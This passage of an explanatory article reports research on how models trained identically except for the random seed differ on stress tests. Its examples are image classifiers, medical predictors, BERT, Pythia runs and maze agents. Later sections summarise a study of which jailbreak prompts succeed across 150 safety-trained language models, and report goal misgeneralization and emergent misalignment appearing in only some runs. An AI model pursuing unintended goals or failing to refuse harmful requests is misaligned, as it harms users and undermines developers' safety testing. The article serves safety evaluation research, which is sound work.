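| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs, about 20 times that on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so most of the variation must come from real differences between the networks. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which runs would do well on the damaged ones. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its runs still varied, and on photographs with changed contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 runs.

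The 1,000 ImageNet networks that Jordan trained show the same effect. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 0.071 points on newer photographs collected to resemble the originals, and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Among any 50 of these networks, one would expect to find two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

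Jordan does not know why the variance grows when the test images differ from the training images. Perhaps some runs rely a little more on outlines and others on texture, which would help or hurt them on many sketches at once. The effect on sketches is much smaller than the effect D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs, so unfamiliar data does not always make runs differ by enough to matter.

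### Eye scans, genes and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used 287 images from a fifth. The runs' accuracy varied more on the fifth camera type than on the ordinary test set, and the small number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the first four camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. If a clinic bought a new type of camera, the same risk score could therefore mean different things depending on which network it had installed.

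The evidence from a similar test on skin conditions is weaker. Ten networks varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). But D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, and chance alone would give at least one p-value that low about one time in nine. They describe the finding as exploratory.

Their most detailed medical case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. They trained it 15 times, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, on records from about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

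Most patients in these hospitals have a routine blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring also have tests at other times. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the staff's concerns, but it also depends on the hospital's routines, which can change. In the stress test, the researchers shifted the recorded times by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and became more spread out. One network was affected far more than another that differed only in its seed. The changes reversed decisions by both networks, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

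Simple models can be underspecified too. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants almost always occur together in groups, so a model can use any one variant to represent its group. Each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. They performed about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on people the researchers classified as non-British. A model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

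### Fine-tuned BERT models

Early language models had the same problem. One standard task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the usual training data, the first sentence tends to imply the second when they share many words, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The HANS stress test contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the lender sued the borrower" does not imply "the borrower sued the lender". McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds could have matching scores on the ordinary test and still differ widely on these pairs.

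D'Amour and colleagues repeated and extended this experiment. They pretrained BERT (trained it on a large body of general text) from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. Their scores on HANS varied much more and were nearly unrelated to their ordinary scores (rank correlation 0.07). Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results, so a developer who downloads a pretrained model may inherit a weakness that another run of the same pretraining would not have produced.

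The 100 models also varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. Their scores for how similar two sentences were matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the share of women working in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model could therefore be accurate on the task without relying on a strong stereotype.

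Some of this spread may come from the tests. *PolyPythias* also found large differences between seeds on measures of gender bias but suggests that unreliable benchmarks caused them. A short or badly worded test can show a difference between two models that would score alike on other questions about the same behaviour. A developer who finds a large difference on one test should check for it on a second test of the same behaviour before concluding that the models differ.

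### Whether pretraining runs converge

If larger models trained on more text all approached the same predictions, the seed would gradually stop mattering. The evidence so far only partly supports this.

*PolyPythias* compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had shown sudden jumps in loss during training. But runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the value settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on

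0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of them. These are weak models by current standards, which leaves them more room to disagree.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how similar the runs were during training, using five of the ten seeds at each size. They measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' probabilities for the next word piece. The runs start out similar because, before training, they all give nearly equal probability to every piece. They become more alike over roughly the first 256 steps as they learn how common each piece is, then move sharply apart until about step 2,000 as they learn to use the surrounding text in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly become more similar again, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

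The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while the runs diverged, so lower loss is not evidence that two runs are becoming the same model.

The convergence was also uneven. Runs came to agree on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They ended up further apart on rare words than before training. Much of an answer's meaning depends on its nouns and verbs, so two models could be close on average and still give different advice. Fehlauer and colleagues tested models with up to 410 million parameters, so their results do not show whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

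### Agents that learned different goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. If two goals earn the same reward in training, the reward cannot determine which one the agent will pursue elsewhere. The agent may then competently pursue a goal its designer did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied this with over 1,000 agents in simple mazes.

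They first trained 100 agents, with different seeds, to reach a yellow line. They then put each agent in 1,000 new mazes that contained two other objects. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents chose the gem, which suggests they had learned to seek yellow things. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both kinds moved through the maze competently. A trained agent typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

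Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much of the difference between seeds came from which colour channels the agents used, rather than from some agents preferring shape and others colour. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel detects both objects and may choose the line. A regression partly supported this explanation. The agents' preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between a yellow gem and a red line.

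Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. The researchers found it by searching through 22 measurements per agent, and such a search will usually turn up something odd. Still, a developer who had trained only that agent could not have known it was unusual.

### Refusals across 150 language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether repeating the same training would produce a model with the same weaknesses. They took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three pretraining seeds for each. They applied the same safety training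 to each pretrained model twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They tried each of 3,212 known jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They compared these failure rates between models, correcting for the randomness of the answers.

| What two models have in common | Correlation of failure rates | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other |
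|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, but a different safety-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining text, but a different pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the same run nor the same text | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which attack prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining changed this considerably, and also changing the pretraining text made little further difference. The same type of attack was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the pretraining text.

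Reusing the pretraining seed would not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The resulting models' correlations with each other and with the original models averaged 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for models trained on the same text with different seeds. One would expect this if training amplifies tiny rounding differences, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's experiments.

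The overall failure rate depended more on the text, with differences between text collections accounting for about 49% of the variance, pretraining runs for 32% and safety-training seeds for 19%, though the uncertainty on each figure is large. Comparing one model from each of two collections still ranked the collections in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each.

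The differences are smaller than the paper's title suggests. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same pretraining. A safety test of one run is therefore useful evidence about the next, but it will miss some of the new run's weaknesses. The models were also small, and the program that classified their answers missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowered Chang and colleagues' estimate of the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers also labelled answers from four models themselves, and their labels confirmed that models from the same pretraining run resembled each other more than models from different runs did.

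*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, an earlier study of 32 cognitive biases, also found that pretraining mattered most. One such bias is choosing differently when the same outcome is described in other words. Changing the fine-tuning seed changed the bias scores slightly. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning data. The study could not separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of its data because its main models differed in both.

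Fine-tuning can still change safety behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measures harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. One model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. This was the most extreme case the researchers found, and part of the difference probably comes from randomness in generating the answers.

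Two models can also look equally safe after one stage of training and differ after the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), several copies of a partly pretrained model each received a different final portion of text and then the same further training. Copies that refused about equally often after the first stage of safety training lost different amounts of that behaviour in the next. Because the copies had seen different text, the divergence is not purely due to chance, but it is still a reason to test again after every stage.

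### Misbehaviour that appears in only some runs

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared several ways of preparing a model to prevent this during reinforcement learning. Only one set of preparatory texts prevented it with every seed. Each of the other sets, and a simpler method based on prompts, failed in at least one run. The misbehaviour also appeared at widely different points in training depending on the seed, which a curve of the average hides. A method that fails in one run out of five can still have a good average, but a developer who deploys the failed run gets a misaligned model.

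Other evidence suggests that chance in training does not fully explain emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better in general. They found none that behaved clearly better. If no such models exist, the training data produce the misalignment, as with the surgical ink, and choosing another seed won't help. But the search covered only different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, so it may have missed such models.

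Reinforcement learning can also give very consistent results. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to do machine-learning work, using three seeds. On tasks unlike those in training, the three versions succeeded 44%, 42% and 43% of the time. These figures measure capability, not safety. All three versions started from the same fine-tuned model, which probably made their results more similar.

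Many safety studies cannot show whether their results depend on the training seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment, used one seed for each fine-tuned model and warns that its uncertainty intervals leave out variation between training seeds. Retraining every model with several seeds was not feasible for *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, so it generated new answers from the finished models, a check that does not measure variation from retraining.

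### When a retrained model needs new tests

A behavioural test gives evidence about the particular weights tested. A developer who releases exactly those weights doesn't need to know how other training runs would have behaved. Variation between runs matters when a developer retrains the model, when a regulator approves a product that its maker will keep retraining, or when a researcher claims that a training method is safe.

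Passing tests in a few runs is weak evidence for such a claim. If n runs all pass, the failure rate among all possible runs could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no failures appear in three training runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 45% with five runs and 26% with ten. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one agent in 512, a developer would need to train about 1,500 agents. That is feasible for agents in small mazes, which took about 40 minutes each to train, but not for a large language model. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

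How much testing a developer has to repeat depends on what has changed. After a new round of safety training on the same pretrained model, Chang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the old weaknesses will remain, so the developer can start by checking those. After a new pretraining run, the old list of successful attacks is less complete, and the developer should also search for new ones. If larger models do converge further, runs will differ less, and old tests will predict a new model's behaviour better. Developers should still check at least two runs before assuming this for a particular behaviour, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that models can converge on common words while they diverge on rare ones.

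Building a requirement into the training procedure has an advantage over testing for it, because the requirement then holds for every run. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, give an example from records of about 85,000 men treated for prostate cancer. Two types of model trained on the same data predicted, in places, that patients with more advanced cancer were more likely to survive ten years, other things being equal, and the two disagreed about where this happened. The researchers asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower the predicted chance of survival, then restricted the model accordingly. The restricted model performed as well as the original.

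D'Amour and colleagues expected this result. When training is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models already meet the requirement, so imposing it need not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, their kidney model did as well on the ordinary test set without the recorded times as with them. They also warn against averaging all the runs, since some may behave badly on unfamiliar cases. A lender may do better to pick a run that passes its stress tests, provided it then checks that run on new stress cases.

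### Failures that nobody thought to test

Both stress tests and built-in requirements cover only the problems that someone has anticipated. D'Amour and colleagues tested a fifth type of camera because they knew that clinics use different cameras. Passing one stress test is also little reassurance that a model will pass another. Among their 100 BERT models, scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, except when two tests targeted the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues accept that covering the likely failures is a major challenge, and they recommend designing tests for each application rather than relying on standard benchmarks.

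Disagreement between runs can reveal some problems that nobody has anticipated, because measuring it doesn't require a theory of what might go wrong. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs of the same kinds of object. The lender could run several of its models on applications from a region where it plans to start lending. If they disagree much more than usual, staff could examine the disputed cases before the lender enters the region.

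The lender still has to obtain the unusual applications. The method also cannot detect a fault that every run shares. Skin-cancer models that all relied on surgical ink, for example, might agree on every unmarked lesion and be wrong about many.
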